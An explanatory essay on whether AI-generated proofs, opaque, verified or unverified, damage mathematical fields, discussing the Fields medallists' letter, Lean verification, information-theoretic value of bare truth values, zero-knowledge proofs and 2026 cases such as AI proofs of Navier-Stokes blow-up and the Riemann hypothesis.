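# Do opaque or unverified AI proofs damage a field of mathematics for human understanding?

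## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They warned that using AI to mass-produce "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". AI models had offered proofs of decades-old conjectures almost every week that summer, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Three days before the declaration, OpenAI had announced that its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One of the medallists was Terence Tao, who had spent years as a public optimist about AI in mathematics, as Howlett (2026) pointed out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion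 of their discipline*.

The medallists write that famous problems have served as landmarks because solving one was a sure sign that somebody had found new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then worked over the solution for years, in talks, discussions and simplified versions, until ideally it fitted into a textbook for students. A solved problem was therefore a good proxy for understanding, which the medallists call the primary goal. AI companies now use open problems as a benchmark for their models, and the medallists fear that the pursuit of solutions may undermine understanding. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up, without isolating the new ideas and without citing earlier work. They add that an AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" if no mathematicians were willing to take them up and connect them to the rest of the subject.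 The medallists also accept that AI could speed up genuine study, and they think the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, according to M. Levent Doğan, one of two critics in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Some prominent mathematicians did not sign, including Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist. He explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that he agreed with much of the text but would not tell colleagues who care most about solving problems that their temperament is wrong.

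The phrase "true/false" is part of the trouble. Read literally, it describes verdicts without reasons, but AI companies have mostly released proofs. A computer has checked some of these line by line, and nobody has checked others at all. These three cases are easy to confuse, so a few definitions are needed.

### Conjectures, proofs and subfields

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people have reason to believe but have not proved. Once somebody proves it, it becomes a theorem. If it makes a claim about all cases, a single counterexample, a case in which it fails, refutes it. The evidence for a conjecture can be enormous without amounting to a proof. Computers had confirmed the first 12 trillion cases of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), but mathematicians still considered it open until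 November 2026.

A proof is an argument that rules out exceptions. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the strict definition, which goes back about a century to the German mathematician David Hilbert. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last statement is the one proved.

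Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to submit an article in that form. Mathematicians write prose for colleagues and leave out steps that a colleague can fill in. William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, described the practice in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, an essay he submitted in October 1993. As a graduate student he learned that each field has theorems and techniques that everybody accepts, which an author may use without proving them or even having read every paper in the bibliography. If he doubted something, he could ask around, and people would explain it or send him to someone who could. The knowledge was mainly in people's heads, and the documents supported it.

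This is why subfields matter to the dispute. A subfield, such as the theory of knots, is a set of questions and methods together with the people who share them. Thurston observed that within a subfield, a mathematician can often explain a significant new proof to a colleague in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, and 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which members of the subfield can read in a few hours or days. A mathematician from a neighbouring subfield may understand very little from any of these. The medallists do not define "fertile ground", but they presumably mean something like a shared way of thinking and open questions that draw people into it.

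### Proofs that a computer checks

Computers have made Hilbert's definition practical. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Hales's list of formally proved theorems includes Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ.

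Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is a programming language and proof checker. An author writes the statement in Lean, with every term defined exactly, and then builds the proof. A core program, the kernel, checks the proof and rejects it if any step fails. Volunteers maintain a large library, Mathlib, of standard definitions and theorems that authors can build on. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalisation.

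Lean's acceptance of a proof has a precise and limited meaning. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has set out to ask of any AI-generated Lean code. A reader should ask if Lean accepts the code, if the code really establishes the theorem written in the file, if it gets through only by way of a kernel bug, and if the theorem in Lean says the same thing as the original in ordinary language. Only the last needs a mathematician's judgement, because a program cannot tell what the author meant. Somebody can confirm that the code passes all four checks without knowing why the theorem holds.

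### Knowing that and understanding why

Adding up the odd numbers shows the difference between knowing that a result is true and understanding why. The totals 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 are all squares. A student can know that this always happens because a trustworthy teacher said so, but drawing the sums with dots shows why. Wrapping an L-shape of three dots around a single dot makes a 2-by-2 square, and wrapping five dots around that makes a 3-by-3 square. Enlarging an n-by-n square takes n dots along one side, n along the other and one for the corner, for a total of 2n + 1, which is the next odd number.

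The person with the drawing can also apply the idea elsewhere. For instance, enlarging a cube of side n to side n + 1 takes 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks. Gowers recalls staring at lists of these numbers at about the age of 11, trying to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but he later understood difference sequences much better than he otherwise would have.

Proofs have always served both to establish that a statement is correct and to give insight into why. According to the essay *Even more on AI and math*, proofs before computers seldom did one without the other, since the best way to make sure a statement was true was to see why. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof of the four-colour theorem with a massive computation, which established that the theorem was true but gave little insight into why. The result was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy had little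 to do with doubts about correctness. People knew the theorem was true but still wanted a proof they could understand.

Generalizing from such cases, Thurston preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, because asking how they prove theorems assumes that progress consists of theorems. He compared this assumption to the common experience of computer beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they never really wanted the list. He also described understanding as taking many forms. One can think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best linear approximation to a curve, or as what appears under an ever stronger microscope, and much of the difference between these disappears in the formal definition. He even considered a single person who could prove all the theorems that a group is heading towards, and his remark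 that the theorems "are wasted if nobody else learns them" now seems to apply to AI as well.

The medallists' language is close to Thurston's. He wrote in 2010 that mathematics exists only in a living community that "breathes life into ideas both old and new" (*W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019).

Not everyone accepted the thesis, then or now. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote Thurston often forget that he was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* they praised his essay but thought he had avoided the key issues, including honesty in print about what an author has proved. Hales's priorities are closer to theirs, as he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability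 as a support for science.

Zibrowius (2026) makes a different complaint in *Disgusted by AI?*, calling the talk of a community devoted to shared understanding a fairy tale. He argues that mathematicians have always given much more credit to whoever proved a theorem first than to whoever explained it well. Thurston recognized this emphasis on credit for theorems and thought it held mathematics back. Thurston's thesis is more convincing as an account of what mathematics is for than of how mathematicians reward each other.

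### A verdict, an opaque proof and an unverified proof

A small hypothetical subfield studies networks with an invented property called "balanced," whose definition does not matter. For forty years its members have tried to prove the round-trip conjecture, that every balanced network has a route visiting each point exactly once and ending where it began. They have proved it for a few special families and found no exception.

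Now suppose that an AI company with a faultless record announces that the conjecture is true and publishes nothing else. The researchers then have a **bare truth value**, meaning that they know the statement is true but have no argument for it. They can stop looking for exceptions.

Suppose instead that the company publishes two million lines of Lean. Outside groups run the checker and confirm that the theorem in the file is the round-trip conjecture. The researchers now have a verified but **opaque proof**. Anybody can follow any single step, but nobody can yet explain why balance forces a round trip to exist. Opacity in this sense depends on the readers as well as the proof, so it can end. It ends through digestion, the work of reading, simplifying and explaining a proof until others can use its ideas.

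Or suppose that the company posts 300 pages of fluent mathematical English. Each page looks plausible, but no competent reader has reached the end and no formal version exists. This is an **unverified proof**, and the researchers still do not know whether the conjecture is true. One false step could invalidate the whole argument, along with any paper that relies on it. The manuscript may feel more enlightening than the Lean file because it is full of explanations, but what they explain may be false.

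Whether anyone has confirmed a proof and whether anyone understands it are thus separate questions. Knowing whether a person or a machine produced the proof settles neither, as two events on 20 November 2026 showed. In one, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. By the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

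On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. So Masullo's proof, though written for human readers, was not verified, unlike the proof that nobody could read.

A single release can also belong to two categories. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement does not correspond to the written proof. In such a case, the Lean check may verify the theorem but leave the written argument unverified.

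An opaque proof is also different from an opaque prover. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that the steps of the four-colour computation are transparent in principle but too many to check by hand, whereas nobody can directly interpret how a language model comes up with an argument. The argument may still be readable. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and human mathematicians then checked the result, came to understand it and presented it to others.

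### Contamination as a claim to test

The medallists' sentence goes further than Thurston's thesis. If mathematicians exist to produce human understanding, a result that nobody understands leaves their work undone, but it doesn't necessarily make that work harder. The medallists claim that it does. The harm they allege is **contamination**, meaning that a field becomes a worse place for people to gain insight because bare truth values, opaque proofs or unverified proofs have entered it.

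The closest wording to "damage" in the debate comes from *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay that asks mathematicians not to "pollute the commons with LLM-generated mathematics" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and OpenAI's systems). The essayist expects a serious loss of understanding even if people carefully digest every machine proof, because they think people understand mathematics better when they make it themselves. The objection is therefore to handing over the proving at all, however clear the proofs are.

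An AI result contaminates a field if it leaves the field worse off than it would have been without the result. A decline after the result arrived is not enough to show this, since fields also decline for other reasons. The loss of an open problem does not count as harm by itself either. András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no merit in keeping problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. Any harm could come about because others build on false results, because researchers lose the incentive to work on a question that a machine has settled, because students lose the problems they would have trained on, or because proofs arrive faster than people can explain them.

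## What a field learns from a bare truth value

Suppose the specialists in balanced networks were already 95% confident in the round-trip conjecture when the AI company announced that it was true. The announcement raises their confidence to 100%, and information theory gives a way to measure that increase.

### Measuring the answer

An answer provides −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the recipient gave to that answer beforehand. The result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Specialists gave the round-trip conjecture a 95% chance of being true, so learning that it is true provided −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. Learning that it was false would have provided −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. Weighted by the specialists' probabilities, the average is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.3, or about 0.29 bits. The average for a yes-or-no answer can never exceed one bit.

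| Confidence beforehand | Bits in "true" | Bits in "false" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

People in the same field can learn different amounts from the same answer, because they differ in how confident they already were. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs, so for the moment his field had little more than the answers. One answer was that the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimisation problems, is true. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and had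 never doubted the conjecture, though many of her colleagues had. She learned almost nothing from the answer itself, while an undecided colleague learned a full bit. The unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, got a positive answer, the opposite of what most experts expected.

Experts can also be too confident. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. The problems a model solves are not a random sample, and not every problem had a favoured answer. Still, a specialist who is 95% confident in every open conjecture in her field is probably overconfident.

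The answer can also save work. A researcher who splits her time evenly between trying to prove a conjecture and trying to refute it can, once she knows the answer, put all her time into the side that can succeed, which at most doubles her useful effort. More generally, if she was already spending a fraction f of her time on the right side, the gain is at most a factor of 1/f. If she spends 95% of her time on proof and 5% on refutation, learning that the conjecture is true makes her at most 5% more effective, while learning that it is false could make her up to 20 times more effective. These are upper limits because the two kinds of work overlap, and a failed attempt to build a counterexample often shows something about why the conjecture holds.

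A similar limit applies to neighbouring questions. If A is the conjecture and B is any other statement, the probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which cannot exceed P(B)/P(A). Learning that a conjecture with a probability of 95% is true can therefore raise the probability of another statement from 50% to at most 52.6%. This assumes that people have already worked out how the statements are related, which mathematicians do only in part.

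Bits measure surprise, which is a poor guide to importance. A decimal digit of π that nobody has looked at carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, roughly 45 times as much as learning that a conjecture already thought 95% likely is true. The calculation also leaves out understanding, which Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, regards as the real product of mathematical work.

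The most important thing missing from a bare truth value is a motive to work on the problem. Another result in the October release was that a computer with very little memory gains nothing essential from making random choices. According to Aaronson, this was never in serious doubt, yet a whole subcommunity had devoted itself to proving it. Its members learned almost nothing from the answer and lost their main goal. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes spending a couple of years of graduate school on a problem in quantum information theory. He learned a lot of mathematics from the struggle, and also that he could solve hard problems. If somebody had posted the answer before he began, he might have worked on something else.

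### Theorems that begin with "if"

Mathematicians use conjectures before they are proved. They prove statements of the form "if H holds, then T holds", and whole literatures depend on a single H. For example, the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for a large family of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. In practice, this means that no fast algorithm can do it.

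All of these conditional theorems remain valid once H is settled. If H is true, T follows outright. If H is false, "if H, then T" is still correct, because its proof never depended on H being true. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) add that nobody systematically goes through mathematical knowledge removing the if-clauses, so interesting results that depend on a conjecture remain valid whether or not it is true. They make this point while attacking OpenAI's release, arguing that a machine-checked proof no human can read transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified", and is of no use to anyone. But if conditional theorems remain valid either way, that bit also does little damage to the existing literature.

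A conditional theorem "if H, then T" stays valid whether H turns out to be true or false, but its value changes. If H is true, the theorem becomes more valuable because T no longer depends on an assumption. OpenAI's release included a proof that the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the nontrivial zeros at real part exactly 1/2, but Leech and colleagues note that it was enough to make many other results unconditional. If H is false, T goes back to being an open question, and "if H, then T" has almost no value as a bare statement, since a false hypothesis implies anything.

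The proof of the conditional theorem can still be useful in that case. Proofs of hardness results that rest on the Unique Games Conjecture, for instance, convert one kind of problem into another, and the conversion works whether or not the conjecture holds. The conclusions may also have other support. Moshkovitz noticed that OpenAI's paper contained direct proofs of the main hardness results that don't use the conjecture.

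### What a proof adds to truth

Georg Kreisel, an Austrian-born logician, asked what more we know when we have proved a theorem than when we know only that it is true. He was especially interested in proofs that use restricted means.

Someone who knows only that there are infinitely many primes has no bound on how far past 7 the next one might be. Euclid's proof gives a bound. It multiplies the primes up to 7 and adds 1 to get 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211. Dividing 211 by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be new, and the next prime after 7 is at most 211. This bound is loose, since the next prime is 11.

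In the early 1950s Kreisel studied a harder example. The standard estimate for the number of primes below x is slightly too high at every large x where anyone has checked it. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate falls below the true count infinitely often. He gave one argument for the case where the Riemann hypothesis is true and another for the case where it is false, so the theorem holds either way, but he did not give an x where the estimate is too low. Kreisel showed how to extract from the proof an explicit upper bound on the first such x. Knowing only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true would have let Littlewood drop one of his two cases, but it would not have brought him closer to the bound.

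A proof of the round-trip conjecture might likewise contain a procedure for finding the route, or show that a property much weaker than balance is enough. The specialists would get neither of these from learning only that the conjecture is true.

### Proofs that convey only truth

Cryptographers have shown that convincing evidence for a theorem need not reveal any part of the reason it is true. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined a zero-knowledge proof, an exchange of messages in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without conveying anything else. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, give the definition in terms of a trusted oracle, an imaginary authority that only confirms that the statement is true. Anything the second party can efficiently compute after the exchange, she could also have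 efficiently computed after hearing from the oracle.

Their best-known protocol concerns colouring. Take a network of points, some of them joined by lines, and try to colour every point red, white or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For large networks this can be extremely hard. The textbook *Cryptography* calls the person with a valid colouring Peggy and the person she wants to convince Vic. They repeat the following round many times:

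1. Peggy shuffles the three colours at random, so that all her red points might become blue, all her blue points white and all her white points red. The colouring is still valid.
2. She writes the new colour of each point on a slip of paper and locks each slip in its own box.
3. Vic picks any line in the network.
4. Peggy opens the two boxes at its ends, and Vic checks that the colours differ.

If Peggy has no valid colouring, at least one line must have the same colour at both ends or an improper slip in one of its boxes. In a network with 10 lines, Vic finds a bad line with probability at least 1/10 in each round. Her chance of passing 100 rounds is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000, and more rounds can make it as small as Vic likes.

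If Peggy is honest, Vic sees two different colours in each round, and the shuffle makes every pair of different colours equally likely. He cannot combine the rounds into a colouring, since "red" in one round is unrelated to "red" in the next. On paper or over a network, encryption replaces the boxes, so the result depends on the assumption that secure encryption exists.

To prove that Vic learns nothing else, Goldreich and colleagues use a simulator, a procedure Vic can run without Peggy to produce a fake record of their conversation. He guesses which line he will pick, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, fills the other boxes with anything and locks them all. Then he picks a line the way he normally would. If it is the line he guessed, he opens the two boxes and keeps the round. If not, he discards the round and tries again. With 10 lines, he needs about 10 attempts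 for each round he keeps.

No efficient test can distinguish a record Vic makes himself, without knowing any colouring, from a record of a real conversation with Peggy. He could therefore have learned from his own record anything he could learn from talking to her. The real conversation convinces him only because Peggy had to lock the boxes before he chose and could not go back and try again. For the same reason, his record would not convince anyone else.

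Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1987) extends the method from colouring to all theorems, showing that anyone with a formal proof can efficiently convert it into a zero-knowledge proof. The audience learns that a proof below a certain length exists and that the prover knows one. In principle, then, an AI company could convince the world that it had a proof of the round-trip conjecture while telling specialists almost nothing except that the conjecture is true.

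This result is more exact than the calculation in bits because it does not depend on anybody's prior confidence. It means that a bare truth value is the least a person can receive and still be convinced. It also suggests why learning only the truth value might be harmless, since Vic can still compute everything he could before. However, the theorem covers only what Vic can work out. It does not cover what he loses if he was enjoying the search for a colouring and gives up because Peggy has one.

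### When the answer changes what people do

A negative answer can end a research programme. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no such algorithm exists, so nobody has had reason to look for one. Ending a hopeless search loses only what people would have discovered along the way, but that loss can be real. DeMillo and Lipton point out that a wrong proof is sometimes valuable because refuting it leads to new mathematics.

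A field learns less from being told only that a conjecture is false than from seeing a counterexample. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Levent Alpöge used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in 2026. People could examine the counterexample. If they had received only the verdict, they would still have stopped trying to prove the conjecture, but they would not have known where it fails or whether a slightly weaker version is true. They could at least have searched for a counterexample, knowing that one exists.

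A positive answer can also redirect effort. Some researchers doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, and one way to refute it would have been to find a fast algorithm that beat the standard method on the problems it covers. They now have good reason to work on something else. Moshkovitz, however, is still interested in the question even though it is settled, and thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural construction than the one in OpenAI's paper, which she called "alien craziness".

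A positive answer to a slightly different question is more worrying. Scientific American reported that the Navier-Stokes problem has been solved as written by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize. But the solution relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, and many experts think of the problem without such a force. It is unclear whether anyone can extend the proof to that version. A mathematician who heard only that the problem was solved might have left the subject while the question she cared about was still open.

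### Answers that companies hold back

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September 2026, announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The announcement did not include the results, so mathematicians did not learn even the truth values.

Someone working on a famous problem could conclude only that an answer to it might exist. Even if she had been told definitely that the problem was solved, she would not have known whether to try to prove or refute the statement, so she would not have saved the effort that a truth value saves. She would have learned that the usual axioms are enough to settle the question, that some method can do it with some amount of computing, and that a solution might appear any day.

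OpenAI disclosed that it was holding results back. It had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible, explain how they chose the problems, and report how many of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI published its results on 6 October, fifteen days after its announcement, and described the release in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with statistics on the number of problems attempted. Leech and colleagues put this number at about 4,000, so the model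 solved roughly 9% of the problems.

In at least one other confirmed case, a startup called Physical Superintelligence told Aaronson about its proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture several weeks before announcing it. He had to keep the proof secret until then, as he explains in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. Other people working on the conjecture would have had no way of knowing that it had already been proved.

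An inaccurate rumour that two problems had been solved was enough to change what OpenAI, a company with enormous computing power, worked on. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI wrote that it started on the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems on 1 September after hearing that somebody had solved two of them. It later realised that the rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Buckmaster said only that the two had made significant progress on Navier-Stokes, with help from language models, and had not yet published it.

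In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao worries that mathematicians may respond by no longer sharing promising directions. A field could then lose access to its members' ideas before any AI result arrives.

Some people suspect that one or more companies hold a larger stock of unannounced solutions. Outsiders can do little to check, because companies test advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. AGMAI has asked companies to stop testing problems this way.

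## What an opaque but verified proof adds

Suppose the AI company publishes its two million lines of Lean for the round-trip conjecture. Specialists no longer have to take the company's word on whether the conjecture is true, since anybody can run the checker. They can also cite any of the smaller theorems that the file proves along the way. Lean can list the axioms and library results that the proof depends on, so specialists can at least see what kind of mathematics went into it.

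An opaque proof does not give mathematicians the by-products of human work on a problem. In *Discussion*, a thread that Buzzard opened in 2025 on the Lean community's chat site, Tao wrote that people looking for a proof try strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from the failures. Some of what they learn reaches readers through small choices, such as the order of the argument or a change of notation. A machine's proof can pass every test and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight". An opaque proof is therefore worth less than one that people understand, but it would contaminate the field only if it were worse than no proof at all.

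### The argument that it does no harm

Four premises are enough to show that it can't be worse:

1. The proof is correct, and it proves the statement people had in mind.
2. People are free to ignore it.
3. Its existence does not change what the field rewards people for.
4. The field did not need the problem to stay open.

If all four hold, the field is no worse off than before, and it gains a theorem that people can cite without knowing the proof.

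A specialist who dislikes the Lean file can leave it unopened, and nothing she reads later will be false because of it. She can still look for her own proof, which her colleagues will value as much as they ever would have, and she and her students still have problems worth working on. Meanwhile, anyone who wants the theorem can use it. The opaque proof does her no harm, provided the field keeps supporting work like hers.

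The premises about rewards and open problems matter because the question is whether the field fares better or worse than it would have without the result. Suppose specialists would have found an illuminating proof ten years later. They lose nothing on the day of the release, but if they then give up, the field will never get that proof.

Correctness is the safest of the four premises when a proof has passed Lean, but it isn't certain. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem, and a formal statement can also differ from the one people meant. Readers are free to ignore the proof, but authors are less free to do so because an editor may ask why they are proving a known theorem.

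Much depends on whether mathematicians would still be rewarded for further work on the theorem, and that looks doubtful because most of the credit goes to the first proof, which the machine has already produced.

Whether a field needs a problem to stay open depends on the problem. On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, Tao (2026) argued that the field needed that one. Engineers already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods, so he thought a proof either way would not transform weather forecasting. He saw the problem's value in what people would discover while working on it, and feared a mainly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". It is easier to accept that a field does not need a technical lemma to stay open when people want the lemma only so they can cite it.

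### How opaque is opaque?

Opaque proofs differ enormously in how much work it would take to make them clear. Some are opaque only because nobody has read them yet. Others are too long for one person, though a group could divide them up. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, put the printed proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, at about ten thousand journal pages. The table assumes someone who reads five pages of dense argument a day, 250 days a year.

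| Proof | Pages | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof | 166 | 33 working days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 10,000 | 8 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, lower estimate | 60,000 | 48 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's estimate | over 250,000 | over 200 years |

A proof could also be unreadable in principle. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Gamburd (2026) ranks proofs by how much of them a human mind has followed. At the far end are proofs so alien, tangled or full of separate cases that nobody could take them in within a lifetime. This groups proofs that are too long with proofs that are too strange. Many readers can divide up a long proof if its parts make sense on their own, so a proof would be unreadable in principle only if neither dividing nor summarizing it made it clearer.

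Yu and Jia think AI systems may already be producing proofs of this kind. They point to theorems in logic which show that, within a given system of axioms, some true statements have no substantially shorter proof. Failing to understand a proof doesn't show that it is such a case, because a better reader might understand it later. Even if nobody could ever understand one proof, the same theorem may have another that people can understand.

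### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's answer was that it can blow up. According to Gamburd, about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours, as 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote, not long after the announcement, nobody had publicly said they had read all 166 pages, though he presumed that people could.

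Some outsiders have since read parts of the proof closely. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) identified some of the places where the paper and its Lean code differ. One estimate in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The matching Lean theorem needs m + 5 because it sums a different series, so it is weaker. At another step, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

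They say only that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing, not that it is wrong. Mathematicians can safely use the theorem as a black box, but a reader who works through the 166 pages to learn why it holds is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

A related proof shows that heavy use of AI need not lead to this. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a smooth outside force can make solutions of several fluid equations blow up, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. AI contributed significantly and Lean had checked the arguments, but the two had also spent weeks reworking them for human readers. Buckmaster then explained the key ideas to Tao (2026) in a phone call that Gamburd puts at half an hour. The method starts from one flow and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower part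 of the flow amplifies each new correction exponentially, until the correction takes over just before blow-up and the next round can begin. Gamburd counts any proof that somebody can explain like this as legible, however it was found.

Work on the problem also continued in the ten weeks after OpenAI's release. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blow-up without the outside force that OpenAI's solution relies on, again with a lot of AI and a Lean formalisation. He considered their paper technically readable but not yet properly written up. He broadly understood the strategy, which is to compute an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact one lies close to it. However, Alpöge and Buckmaster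 had been working on the problem for a year, and it is harder to count the people whom OpenAI's proof may have deterred from entering the subject.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In the same post, Tao ordered that day's AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them, and put the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis last. Alpöge had announced it in a four-page note, with an archive of 175,187 Lean files. He gave no written proof because, as Torres reports, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Without a written proof, there can at least be no mismatch between the written argument and the Lean code like the one in OpenAI's release.

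Many people have checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own check on computers at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, and the final theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems involved and found no errors.

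On 30 November Pagel wrote that no human had read the 17 million lines. She is almost certain that they contain new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but nobody knows where.

Work on explaining the proof had nevertheless begun within a day. On 21 November Rubinstein posted a 164-page working guide, written with several AI models, and the next day he expanded it to 265 pages. It treats only the original Riemann hypothesis, which it derives from two supporting estimates and one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. A patient number theorist can therefore follow the argument down to these hypotheses, but the hypotheses themselves still rest on the Lean code.

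On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, and it passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. At least in this instance, that counts against the fear that machine proofs are hard to compress, but it doesn't mean that anybody understands the shorter proof. The shortest version is apparently not the clearest, since the readable edition is four times as long.

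Line counts are generally a poor measure of opacity. Anthropic also produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines, but mathematicians have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, so a reader baffled by the Lean version can go to the literature. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean proof came before the literature, which people are now trying to write.

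Mathematicians can also ask Alpöge about the proof, since he worked on it with Claude for months, over repeated attempts. Tao expects that having a human author will help people digest the proof, though he thinks this will take some time. His first impression was that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

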